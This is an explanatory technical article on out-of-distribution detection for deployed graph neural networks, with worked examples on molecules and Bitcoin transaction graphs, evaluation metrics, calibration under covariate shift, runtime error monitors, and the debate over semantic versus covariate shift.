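# Out-of-distribution detection for deployed graph neural networks under covariate shift

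## Graph neural networks and out-of-distribution detection

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). Researchers have used GNNs to predict the properties of molecules and to screen payments for fraud. Like other neural networks, a GNN is most reliable on inputs that resemble the examples it learned from. Inputs from the population that the model should handle, as its users define it for the task, are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). An OOD detector flags OOD inputs so that a person or another system can examine them before anyone acts on the model's prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the first survey devoted to the subject, classifies 63 detection methods for graphs.

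### A molecule and a transaction network as graphs

Ethanol can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Without its hydrogen atoms, it has three nodes in a row: carbon, carbon and oxygen. The graph is the pair G = (X, A). The feature matrix X has one row per node, which records the atom's element. With one column for carbon and one for oxygen, its rows are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for each node, with a 1 where a bond joins two atoms and a 0 elsewhere, so its rows are (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0).

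*Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019) released the Elliptic data set, a graph in which each node is a Bitcoin transaction and each edge is a flow of currency from one transaction to the next. Each of the 203,769 nodes has 166 features, including the transaction fee and the number of inputs and outputs. The adjacency matrix A has more than 41 billion cells, but only 234,355 hold an edge. Elliptic, the blockchain-analysis company that supplied the data, labelled 4,545 transactions as illicit (such as scams and ransomware) and 42,019 as licit (such as exchanges and miners). The rest have no label. The data cover 49 time steps about two weeks apart, and no edge connects transactions from different steps. Weber and colleagues trained classifiers to separate illicit from licit transactions on the first 34 steps and tested them on the last 15.

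Accuracy figures from the Elliptic datasets need careful interpretation. In *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026) describe an audit which found that some of Elliptic's features contain information from the test period. They also rebuilt the features of Elliptic++, an extension that labels Bitcoin addresses, using only information available at the time of prediction. A random forest's F1 score on illicit addresses (which combines the share of them it finds with the share of its flags that are correct) then fell from 0.846 to 0.291.

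### Message passing and readout

A GNN gives every node a vector, which starts as the node's row in X, and then updates all the vectors in rounds. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models follow this one scheme, which they named message passing. In each round, node v first collects a message from its neighbours u:

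mᵥ = Σᵤ M(hᵥ, hᵤ, eᵥᵤ)

Here hᵥ and hᵤ are the current vectors of the two nodes, and eᵥᵤ describes the edge between them, for example whether a bond is single or double. The new vector for node v is then U(hᵥ, mᵥ). The model learns M and U from data.

Ethanol shows the effect under a simple rule in which each node adds its neighbours' vectors to its own. After one round, the outer carbon has (1, 0) + (1, 0) = (2, 0), the middle carbon has (2, 1) and the oxygen has (1, 1). The outer carbon's vector still includes nothing from the oxygen, which is two bonds away. A second round changes it to (2, 0) + (2, 1) = (4, 1), which does include the oxygen's contribution. In general, k rounds give each node a vector that reflects its neighbourhood out to k steps (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018, *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*).

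Weber and colleagues used a common variety, the graph convolutional network (GCN), which performs one round for all nodes at once:

H′ = σ(Â H W)

H stacks the current node vectors, W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a non-linear function, typically one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix Â is A with a link added from each node to itself and every entry rescaled by the number of links at each of the two nodes it connects. With the added links, the outer carbon in ethanol has two links and the middle carbon has three, so the bond between them gets the weight 1/√(2 × 3), or about 0.41. For the transaction network, the last layer turns each node's vector into a probability for each class.

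A prediction about a whole molecule needs one more step, the readout, which combines the atoms' vectors into a single vector for the graph. The numbering of the atoms is arbitrary, so the readout must not depend on it, and a sum meets that condition. Before any message passing, the node vectors of ethanol and dimethyl ether both sum to (2, 1), because the molecules have the same three atoms. After one round, the sum is (5, 2) for ethanol and (4, 3) for dimethyl ether, which has its oxygen in the middle. The sums now differ because message passing has added information about how the atoms are arranged.

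Xu and colleagues compared readouts, which combine a graph's node vectors into a single graph vector. They found that a sum can preserve the full collection of node vectors, an average preserves only their proportions, and a maximum preserves only which distinct vectors occur. On ethanol's raw features, the sum is (2, 1), for two carbons and one oxygen, the average is (⅔, ⅓), and the maximum is (1, 1). A molecule with four carbons and two oxygens has the same average as ethanol, and every molecule of carbon and oxygen has the same maximum. A detector that uses only the graph vector therefore cannot detect differences that the readout removes.

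### Node-level and graph-level detection

In the transaction network, OOD detection applies to individual nodes. Suppose a new kind of scam appears after training. Its payments flow to and from ordinary exchanges, so ID and OOD nodes are adjacent in the same graph, and message passing mixes their vectors.

In a chain of five transactions with a single feature, four familiar transactions have the value 1, and the new one, a scam in the middle, has the value 5. A GCN in the form that Xu and colleagues give averages each node with its neighbours. After one round, the middle node has (1 + 5 + 1)/3 = 7/3, and each of its direct neighbours has (1 + 1 + 5)/3, which is also 7/3. The scam and the two ordinary payments beside it now have identical vectors, so the learned weights that follow cannot separate them. The blurring is rarely so complete in practice, because real networks have many features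 and some GNNs give a node's own vector extra weight. Cai and colleagues point out that mixing can make an OOD node look familiar and can also make an ID node look strange.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, include the dependence between nodes in their definition of the task. Their detector takes a node and its ego-graph, meaning the neighbours up to a set distance and the edges among them, whereas detectors for photographs usually judge each picture independently. Node-level studies also differ in whether the graph used for training already contained the test nodes, without labels. The training graph in Elliptic did not contain them, because the test transactions belong to later time steps that share no edges with the earlier ones.

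In graph-level detection, each molecule is a complete sample, and its vector does not depend on other molecules. *GDDA* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines the graph vector as h = Readout(GNN(G)) and runs its detector on h. Detection is difficult because a molecule may contain only familiar atoms in a new arrangement, as dimethyl ether would for a model trained only on alcohols.

Researchers define OOD graphs differently. *Unifying Unsupervised Graph-Level Anomaly Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces UB-GOLD, a benchmark of 35 data sets. In some, the OOD graphs come from a class absent from training, and in others they come from a different data set. In others still, they are molecules that differ from the training molecules in size, scaffold (the molecule's core framework) or protein target. He and colleagues count only graphs of unknown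 classes as OOD, so they treat a molecule of a known class as ID even when it comes from an unfamiliar source.

### The detector and its measures

A detector gives each input z a detection score S(z), with higher values meaning more likely OOD, and flags the input when S(z) exceeds a threshold τ. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, which are ID inputs that the detector flags, but the detector then misses more OOD inputs. Some papers reverse the sign. Wang and colleagues describe a larger value as a sign of OOD in their text, but the rule they print flags small values.

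Suppose a detector has scored ten molecules, five from each group. The last two columns of the table show which ones it flags at each of two thresholds.

| Detection score | True group | Flagged at τ = 0.85 | Flagged at τ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | ID | no | no |
| 0.15 | ID | no | no |
| 0.20 | ID | no | no |
| 0.30 | ID | no | no |
| 0.40 | OOD | no | yes |
| 0.60 | OOD | no | yes |
| 0.70 | OOD | no | yes |
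| 0.85 | ID | no | yes |
| 0.90 | OOD | yes | yes |
| 0.95 | OOD | yes | yes |

The most common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher detection score than a random ID input, with ties counting as half. The list contains 5 × 5 = 25 OOD-ID pairs. The OOD molecules at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70 each outrank four ID molecules, and those at 0.90 and 0.95 outrank all five. The detector therefore ranks 22 of the 25 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 88%. Random guessing would give 50% on average.

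FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures performance at one strict threshold. Its value depends on which group counts as "positive", and that choice varies between papers.

- With ID as the positive group, the threshold must accept at least 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that slip through. With only five ID molecules, 95% means all five, so the threshold is 0.85. Three of the five OOD molecules pass unflagged, and FPR95 is 60%.
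- With OOD as the positive group, the threshold must catch at least 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm. The threshold must now lie just under 0.40. One ID molecule in five raises an alarm, and FPR95 is 20%.

The same detector on the same ten molecules thus has an FPR95 of 60% or 20%, and converting one figure to the other requires the full list. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and Cai and colleagues treat ID as positive, while *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats OOD as positive. The paper by He and colleagues reports FPR95 without defining it but cites the 2017 paper for it, which suggests that its figures are shares of missed OOD graphs. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), studies cite one another while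 switching between the two versions without explanation.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common OOD inputs are. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. One standard way to compute the area is to average the precision at each point where the detector flags another OOD input. From the top of the list down, those precisions are 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, so AUPR is about 88%. Treating ID as the positive group and working up from the bottom gives 92.5%. If each ID molecule appeared ten times, making OOD molecules rarer, AUROC and both versions of FPR95 would not change, but AUPR for the OOD group would drop to 57%, because the ID molecule at 0.85 would become ten false alarms. AUPR figures are therefore not comparable between test sets with different proportions of OOD inputs.

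A detector with a good AUROC can also perform poorly at the threshold someone uses. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN, a detector for image classifiers, on a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. ODIN's AUROC was 89.9% with pictures of house numbers as the OOD inputs, but it missed 50.9% of them at the threshold that raised a false alarm on 5% of the ID photographs.

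### Neighbouring tasks

Anomaly detection flags departures from what is considered normal. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add that it treats everything normal as one group, whatever classes that group contains. When the normal population is also the ID population, anomaly detection and OOD detection coincide, which is why Wang and colleagues could test methods for both on one benchmark. In the transaction network, the two can differ. An investigator may consider an illicit payment an anomaly, but it is ID for a classifier that learned from licit and illicit examples. A licit payment from a new kind of service could be OOD.

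In open-set recognition, a model must reject inputs from unknown classes and sort the rest correctly into the known ones. An OOD detector can work alongside a classifier in this way, but it can also work without one, and some detectors learn from graphs that have no class labels.

Unlike detection, OOD generalization aims to keep predictions accurate when the inputs change. In *A Survey of Graph Neural Networks in Real world*, Ju, Yi and colleagues (2024) present the two as the main responses to unfamiliar graphs. Given a molecule with a scaffold absent from training, a generalization method is designed to predict its properties correctly, whereas a detector should flag the molecule if the task defines new scaffolds as OOD.

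## Why a deployed graph model needs a check on its inputs

The case for running an OOD detector beside a graph model rests on four premises:

1. Graph models lose accuracy on inputs unlike their training data.
2. A model's own confidence does not reliably indicate that loss.
3. A detector can measure how unfamiliar an input is before anyone knows its true label.
4. A person or another system can do something better with a flagged input than act on the model's prediction.

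A detector for unfamiliar inputs is useful only if the model is less accurate on those inputs and its confidence does not fall along with its accuracy. It must also be possible to measure how unfamiliar an input is, and flagging an input must sometimes lead to a better decision.

### Fraud screening and molecular screening

In e-commerce, graph models assess a transaction using its links to accounts, devices and payment tokens. When fraudsters change their methods, the model receives transactions unlike those it was trained on. Cai and colleagues suggest that a detector could send such transactions for additional checks before software approves or rejects them.

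Drug researchers use graph models to choose which compounds to test in the laboratory. *Optimizing OOD Detection in Molecular Graphs* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learned from drugs against Gram-negative bacteria but screens a collection that also contains drugs against Gram-positive bacteria, the other main group. Those drugs work by different mechanisms, so the model's predictions for them may be wrong, and such errors waste laboratory work and delay new treatments. A detector that flagged these drugs would prompt researchers to validate them before using the predictions to decide which experiments to run first. The example describes what a detector could do and doesn't measure the savings from one in use.

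### Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Out-of-Distribution Generalization of GNNs*, measured the loss for a GCN that classifies nodes under covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. They tested it on Cora and Arxiv, which are networks of papers that cite one another, and on Twitch, a network of gamers.

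| Graph | What changes | Score on familiar nodes | Score on shifted nodes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Words in the papers | 71.47 | 65.85 | 5.62 |
| Cora | Number of links per paper | 74.31 | 56.05 | 18.26 |
| Arxiv | Publication date | 73.28 | 70.38 | 2.90 |
| Arxiv | Number of links per paper | 78.06 | 59.05 | 19.01 |
| Twitch | Language | 74.45 | 52.32 | 22.13 |

The loss depends heavily on what changes. On Arxiv, the GCN lost 3 points on newer papers and 19 on papers with a different number of links. Better design helped only a little. A network that Guo and colleagues built to withstand such shifts still lost 15 points on Cora when the number of links changed.

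*Beyond Scaffold Splits* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing test molecules. Both keep molecules with the same scaffold together, but one reserves the most remote and isolated scaffolds for the test. A message-passing network that predicted whether molecules cross the blood-brain barrier had an AUROC of 0.888 on the ordinary test scaffolds and 0.659 on the remote ones. For intestinal absorption, AUROC fell from 0.683 to 0.527, close to chance. For liver injury, it fell only from 0.765 to 0.733, in a single run.

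*BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 150 model-task combinations, and even the best model's average error was three times as high on OOD molecules as on ID ones. This result supports the case for a monitor less directly, because the paper defined OOD molecules as those with rare values of the property being predicted. A detector has access to a molecule's structure but not to that value, and some of these molecules may have ordinary structures.

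The size of the loss also depends on how researchers split their data. According to *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), random splits overstate a model's performance because they put very similar molecules in both the training and test sets, while splits that maximize dissimilarity understate it. Splits by date give the most realistic estimates, but most public data sets lack the dates. The drop from 0.888 to 0.659 therefore comes from a stress test, and a laboratory's next batch of compounds might show a smaller drop.

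A model's performance can collapse without any obvious change in its inputs, as happened on the Elliptic transaction data, which are ordered in time. Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, scored models on each test step separately. Every model's F1 collapsed after step 42, when the share of illicit transactions fell from 11.1% to 1.8%, and later to 0.3%. Yet the distance between each test step's features and those of the training data barely changed.

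Part of this collapse comes from the drop in the number of illicit transactions. Suppose a model finds 70% of illicit transactions and wrongly flags 2% of licit ones. At step 42, with 116 illicit and 929 licit transactions, its F1 is 0.75. At step 46, with 3 illicit and 957 licit, its F1 is 0.17, because it makes about 19 false flags and only about two correct ones. This can happen without any unfamiliar transactions, in which case an OOD detector would have nothing to flag. The illicit transactions may also have changed in kind, but there are so few of them that the change would barely affect a comparison of all transactions.

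Replacing the model sometimes works better than monitoring it. In Maganti's tests, a random forest that used only the transactions' features reached an F1 of 0.821 over the whole test period, compared with 0.689 for the best GNN. The Elliptic dataset's features contain information from the test period, which may inflate both scores.

### Confidence under shift

A model is calibrated if the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derived what happens to a simple two-class graph model when noise is added to the node features. The model averages the features of each node's neighbours and turns the result into an output t, which is larger the more certain the prediction. If the model was calibrated before the change, then afterwards

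confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), but accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−κt)),

where

κ = (4h(1 − h)ρ + 1) / (4h(1 − h)ρ + 1 + γ).

Here h is the share of edges that join nodes of the same class, ρ is the strength of the class signal relative to the original noise, and γ is the variance of the added noise relative to that of the original noise. Any added noise reduces κ below 1 and makes the model overconfident. With h = 0.8, ρ = 1 and γ = 1, κ is 1.64/2.64, or 0.62, and predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 80% of the time. With γ = 3, they are right about 68% of the time.

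Bahi then added noise to five real graphs. On roman-empire, average confidence went from 7 percentage points below accuracy to 57 points above it. On minesweeper, confidence exceeded accuracy by 7 points at first and by 29 at the end. On a third graph, questions, where the model was right 97% of the time, the gap barely changed. These models were simpler than most deployed GNNs, and the shift was artificial. Bahi calls it covariate shift, although added noise also weakens the relation between features and labels.

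This kind of overconfidence is easy to correct with labels from the shifted data. Dividing all outputs by one suitable number, the temperature, brought the average gap between confidence and accuracy below 0.025 on all five graphs. But a team that has just deployed a model usually doesn't have those labels. When Bahi estimated the temperature without labels, the method estimated 81% accuracy on the amazon-ratings graph, where the true figure was 38%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.085 to 0.432.

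Confidence can rise as accuracy falls. Zheng and colleagues also trained a network without message passing to predict which molecules cross the blood-brain barrier. Its average predicted probability of crossing rose from 0.71 in the least remote fifth of the test molecules to 0.91 in the most remote fifth, while the share that do cross fell from 0.65 to 0.14. The graph network did not rank the molecules in reverse like this.

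These results mean that after the data have changed, a user cannot assume that predictions made with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. Confidence can still be useful, because an overconfident model may be less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and some detectors depend on that difference.

### Applicability domains and the measurement of unfamiliarity

Chemists already stated which inputs a model is valid for. A quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from its structure, and regulators can use these predictions when they assess chemicals. The model's applicability domain is the set of chemicals for which its predictions are reliable.

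In November 2004, member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for judging models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure. Under the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), a model should have a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, "a defined domain of applicability", measures of how well it fits and predicts, and an explanation of the mechanism if possible. The accompanying note explains that every model is limited in the structures, physicochemical properties and mechanisms of action for which it can predict reliably. The note doesn't prescribe a method for finding those limits, but it recommends further work on one. The domain of applicability is still on the model checklist in the OECD's (2023) assessment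 framework.

An OOD detector automates this check and applies it to every input. The measurement itself needs no labels. To find their remote scaffolds, Zheng and colleagues described each scaffold by a vector of physicochemical properties. They then calculated its distance r from the median scaffold and its average distance d to the ten nearest scaffolds. After converting both to ranks between 0 and 1, they took the average:

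q = ½ rank(r) + ½ rank(d)

A scaffold with ranks of 0.9 and 0.7, for example, has q = 0.8. The distance r identifies scaffolds far from the centre of the data, and d identifies those with few near neighbours, including any in a gap near the centre.

How novel a molecule appears depends on how it is described. Zheng and colleagues measured novelty using physicochemical properties and three kinds of fingerprint, which are lists of the structural fragments in a molecule. The rank correlations between these four measures ranged from −0.09 to 0.84 and averaged 0.32. In a database of marine natural products, 80% of the compounds were more novel by their physicochemical properties than any molecule in one of the training sets, yet such compounds can look close to the training data by their fingerprints. A detector that uses only one description can therefore miss molecules that another would identify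 as novel.

### What to do with a flagged input

A flag can lead to a human review, a laboratory test or a decision not to use the prediction at all. Suppose that a review costs c and reveals the correct answer, and that acting on a wrong prediction costs L. Reviewing flagged inputs then pays on average if

P(wrong | flagged) × L > c.

If reviewing a flagged input costs a tenth as much as a mistake, reviews are worthwhile when the model is wrong on more than one flagged input in ten. The cost of reviewing flagged inputs that the model got right limits how many a team can afford to flag.

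Drug discovery has a workflow of this kind. *Representation-aware conformal prediction for reliable uncertainty quantification in drug-target affinity* proposes a model that predicts how strongly a compound binds to a protein and gives an interval for each prediction. Compounds with strong predicted binding and a narrow interval become priority candidates, and those with a wide interval are checked by experiment. The benefit of this sorting has not yet been measured in a working laboratory.

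### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

The inequality contains the probability that a flagged prediction is wrong, which an OOD detector does not estimate. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) base their objection on this gap in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and argue that a runtime monitor should flag inputs outside that scope. An OOD detector can discard good predictions when the model generalizes to unfamiliar inputs, and it can miss the model's errors on familiar ones.

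Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector to separate this problem from the weaknesses of existing detectors. They paired each of three sets of ID photographs with nine OOD sets and used two neural networks, which gave 54 tests. The simulated detector flagged every OOD photograph and no others. When the OOD photographs showed unknown classes, all its flags were correct because the model had no right answer to choose. However, it missed more than 7% of the model's errors in at least half of the tests. With covariate shift, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

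For example, one of their networks classified 93.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness. The table shows what a perfect OOD detector would achieve on 1,000 ordinary photographs mixed with various OOD ones.

| OOD photographs added | Errors on ordinary photographs | Errors on OOD photographs | Share of errors flagged | Share of flags that are errors |
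|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 brightened | 63 | 196 | 76% | 20% |
| 1,000 of unknown classes | 63 | 1,000 | 94% | 100% |
| 100 of unknown classes | 63 | 100 | 61% | 100% |

The last row is probably closest to ordinary use, where unknown classes are rare and a large share of the errors occur on familiar inputs.

On Cora, Guo and colleagues' GCN was wrong on 26% of familiar papers and 44% of papers with an unfamiliar number of links. With equal numbers of each, a detector that flagged exactly the unfamiliar papers would catch 63% of the errors, but 56% of its flags would fall on correct predictions. Some graph models lose little accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. In *A Machine Learning Benchmarking Framework for Lipid Nanoparticle Transfection Efficiency Prediction* (2025), the message-passing model Chemprop was about as accurate on new scaffolds as on a random split, so flags on those scaffolds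 would have had little value.

### Error monitors under shift

A monitor that predicts errors has to learn what they look like, usually from familiar data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), three of whom were also behind the objection, tested the consequences of this in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Their model finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. An OOD monitor flagged pictures with extreme values of brightness, saturation or two other simple properties. An error monitor flagged pictures for which the model's internal values fell outside the range typical of correct detections.

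On ordinary test pictures, the results supported the objection. The model was wrong on 20% of all pictures and 21% of those the OOD monitor flagged, so its flags were hardly better than random at finding errors. The model was wrong on 38% of the pictures the error monitor flagged.

The ranking of the two monitors reversed on corrupted pictures. Under the strongest noise, the model failed on 82% of pictures. The error monitor caught only 6% of those failures, while the OOD monitor flagged every picture. Dario and colleagues explain that the error monitor depends on the model's internal values, which the noise also disturbs. But under the mildest noise, the OOD monitor flagged almost every picture even though the model was right on 68% of them. Under moderate frosted blur, each monitor caught only about 16% of the errors.

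*Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines* reports a similar division. Networks that predict a distribution of possible responses ranked their errors well on familiar data, but their uncertainty did not change when the data shifted. Ensembles, which compare the predictions of several models, ranked errors less precisely but did signal unfamiliar inputs. Combining the two approaches gave both advantages but required more computation.

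These results support using the two kinds of monitor together. On the ordinary runway pictures, each monitor alone caught about 20% of the model's errors. Together they caught 35%, but they also rejected correct predictions on a fifth of all pictures. Guérin and colleagues note that most OOD methods can serve as error monitors without modification, and they recommend including OOD inputs in tests of error detection. Their objection is therefore mainly about how to judge a monitor, because a high AUROC for separating ID from OOD inputs does not establish that the monitor makes a system safer.

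A check on inputs is easiest to justify when the unfamiliar inputs belong to unknown classes. The classifier must be wrong about these inputs, so every correct flag prevents an error, and the detector is justified even without a record of past mistakes. Under covariate shift, flagging an input is worthwhile only if the model has lost enough accuracy, which helps explain why researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag such inputs at all.

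## Semantic shift and covariate shift on graphs

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a molecule that belongs to a known class but has a scaffold absent from the training data. This is partly because they define shifts and detection targets differently.

Let X be an input and Y its label. For a graph, X includes both the node features and the links. The joint distribution of inputs and labels is the product

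P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X),

and either factor can change between training and use. Gui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GOOD*, a benchmark of 11 graph data sets, define two kinds of shift on this basis:

- In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same.
- In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes and P(X) stays the same.

One of Gui and colleagues' data sets turns pictures of handwritten digits into graphs whose nodes are patches of the picture. For covariate shift, they use five colours for the training digits and a different colour for the test digits, which doesn't change the digit each picture shows. For concept shift, they link each colour to one digit in the training set and remove the link in the test set.

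Suppose the pictures show only 2s and 6s, in equal numbers. In training, 90% of the 2s are red and 90% of the 6s are yellow, but in deployment each digit is equally likely to be red or yellow. The probability that a red digit is a 2 then falls from 90% to 50%, and a model that relies on colour makes many mistakes. Red 2s also fall from 45% of all pictures to 25%, so P(X) changes too. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot build a concept shift of this kind without some covariate shift.

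Semantic shift occurs when inputs appear from classes that were absent from training, but the published formulas for it differ. Yang and colleagues' 2021 survey defines it as a change in P(Y), which also happens when known classes become more or less common, as when illicit transactions became rarer in the Elliptic data. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) require P(Y | X) to change while P(X) stays the same, which is also Gui and colleagues' formula for concept shift. But a new class usually changes P(X) too. For example, adding 8s to a set of handwritten 2s and 6s introduces a shape that none of the existing images have.

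In a simple definition, an input is semantically shifted if its class is not among the training classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to choose the semantic OOD inputs in its tests. Covariate shift is strictly a property of a whole distribution, not of a single graph. Researchers extend the term to single graphs by assigning each one to a domain, such as a colour or a scaffold, and calling the graph shifted if its domain was absent from training.

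### What can change in a graph

Gui and colleagues create covariate shift by choosing a feature they believe is unrelated to the label and giving it different values in training and testing.

| What changes | Example | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Node features | Colour of a digit | Which digit it is |
| Size | Number of words in a sentence, drawn as a grammar tree | Whether the sentence is positive or negative |
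| Scaffold | Core framework of a molecule | Whether the molecule inhibits HIV |
| Base graph | A wheel, tree, ladder, star or path with a small pattern attached | Which pattern is attached |
| Number of links | Citations of a paper | The paper's subject |

Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, create shifts from the links alone. They rank all nodes by one structural property, treat one end of the ranking as ID and treat the rest as OOD. The property can be a node's popularity, its closeness to the most popular node, or the density of links around it. The splits by popularity and closeness imitate the way people collect data, since they often label popular web pages first or follow links outward from a starting point. The density around a node is its clustering coefficient

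c = 2γ / (d(d − 1)),

where d is the number of neighbours and γ is the number of links among them. An account with four trading partners has six possible pairs of partners. If three of those pairs also trade with each other, c = 6/12 = 0.5.

Bazhenov and colleagues tested a GCN on eight graphs, with 70% of the nodes as in-distribution. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% on less popular nodes, 5% on distant nodes and 6% on nodes with sparser surroundings. They also tested a detector that flags nodes whose predicted class probabilities are spread out. Its AUROC was 81% for popularity and 79% for distance, but only 54% for density, so it barely detected the shift that reduced accuracy the most. This may be partly because density is measured by the clustering coefficient, which depends on triangles of linked nodes, and most standard GNNs cannot count these.

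### Four hard cases

He et al. use coloured digits to illustrate the task GDDA addresses. The training graphs are red and yellow 2s and 6s, and the test graphs are cyan, green and purple. A cyan 6 has a known class and a new colour, so it has only covariate shift. A cyan 8 also has a new class, so it has both covariate and semantic shift. These cases are clear because the researchers chose the colours and know that colour does not affect a digit's class.

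A molecule with a new scaffold is a less clear case. Gui and colleagues state that the scaffold should not determine whether a molecule inhibits HIV, but it is part of the molecule and can affect how the molecule binds to a protein. Formally, the covariate shift assumption can still hold, because X is the entire molecule, and the same molecule has the same activity in the same laboratory test wherever it came from. However, even if P(Y | X) stays the same, the patterns a model learned can fail on a new scaffold. For example, a side group that blocks the virus on one scaffold may do nothing on another.

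For a node with familiar features and unfamiliar neighbours, the kind of shift depends on what counts as the input. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, use a simplified model in which a node's label depends on its neighbourhood out to k steps:

Y = Ãᵏ X₁ + noise.

Here X₁ contains one stable feature for every node, and Ã is the rescaled adjacency matrix that a GCN uses. Suppose that k = 1, there is no noise, and Ã averages each node's value with those of its neighbours. A node with the value 1 has the label 1 if its two neighbours also have the value 1, but the label (4 + 1 + 4)/3 = 3 if they both have the value 4. If X is only the node's own feature, the same input has different labels in the two cases, which is concept shift. If X is the ego-graph, the input is new but the rule is unchanged, which is covariate shift.

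A familiar kind of fraud can also appear in a new form. Suppose money launderers used to pass funds along a chain of accounts and now send them from one account to fifty others. If the classes are licit and illicit, the new payments belong to a known class and the shift is covariate. If investigators give each laundering method its own class, the payments belong to a new class and the shift is semantic. The training data may also contain employers who pay fifty employees in this pattern. In that case the pattern now indicates fraud more often, which is concept shift, and an OOD detector would not flag the payments because the pattern is familiar.

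### Opposite labels for the same input

Cai and colleagues point out that a graph of a known class from a new domain can be ID or OOD, depending on what the detector is meant to find. In this table, red is a colour from the training data and cyan is new.

| Test graph | Target: new classes | Target: change of source |
|---|---|---|
| Red 6 | ID | ID |
| Cyan 6 | ID | OOD |
| Red 8 | OOD | ID |
| Cyan 8 | OOD | OOD |

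With equal numbers of the four kinds of graph, a detector that gives every red digit a score of 0 and every cyan digit a score of 1 has an AUROC of 100% when the target is a change of source and 50% when the target is new classes. A detector that recognizes 8s perfectly and ignores colour gets 50% on the first target and 100% on the second. A high AUROC in one setting therefore does not predict performance in the other, and a ranking of methods that mixes the two settings has no clear meaning.

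Some tests cannot distinguish the two abilities. If the test set contains only red 6s and cyan 8s, both detectors score 100%. Wang, Vaze and Han find this problem in common image benchmarks, where pictures of new classes also come from a different collection. Graph benchmarks that take OOD graphs from another data set have the same problem because the features, links and classes can change together. He et al. avoid it by putting every test graph in a new domain, such as a new colour, but their task leaves out new classes in familiar domains, such as the red 8.

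Even under a formal definition, whether data count as OOD depends on the choice of reference distribution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image detectors, call a distribution OOD if practically all of its probability lies where the reference distribution has practically none. If the reference is the training data and no training digit was cyan, a collection of cyan 6s is OOD. Yet Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID when "dog" is a known class. This fits their definition only if the reference population includes blurry photographs of dogs, which the training data may lack. People must therefore decide which population the model is meant to handle, because the training data do not determine it.

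### Three positions on what to flag

All three positions in this debate agree that a detector should flag unknown classes. They differ on known classes in new domains.

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a detector should flag only inputs from new classes. They call this full-spectrum detection. They argue mainly that machine learning aims to produce models that work beyond their training data, and that a detector that rejects every change defeats this aim. In one test, a model was trained to recognize COVID-19 from chest X-rays in a regional Spanish image bank. The detector should accept chest X-rays from a hospital in Hannover and reject X-rays of hands and pictures of everyday objects. If it rejected every image from Hannover, the hospital could not use the model.

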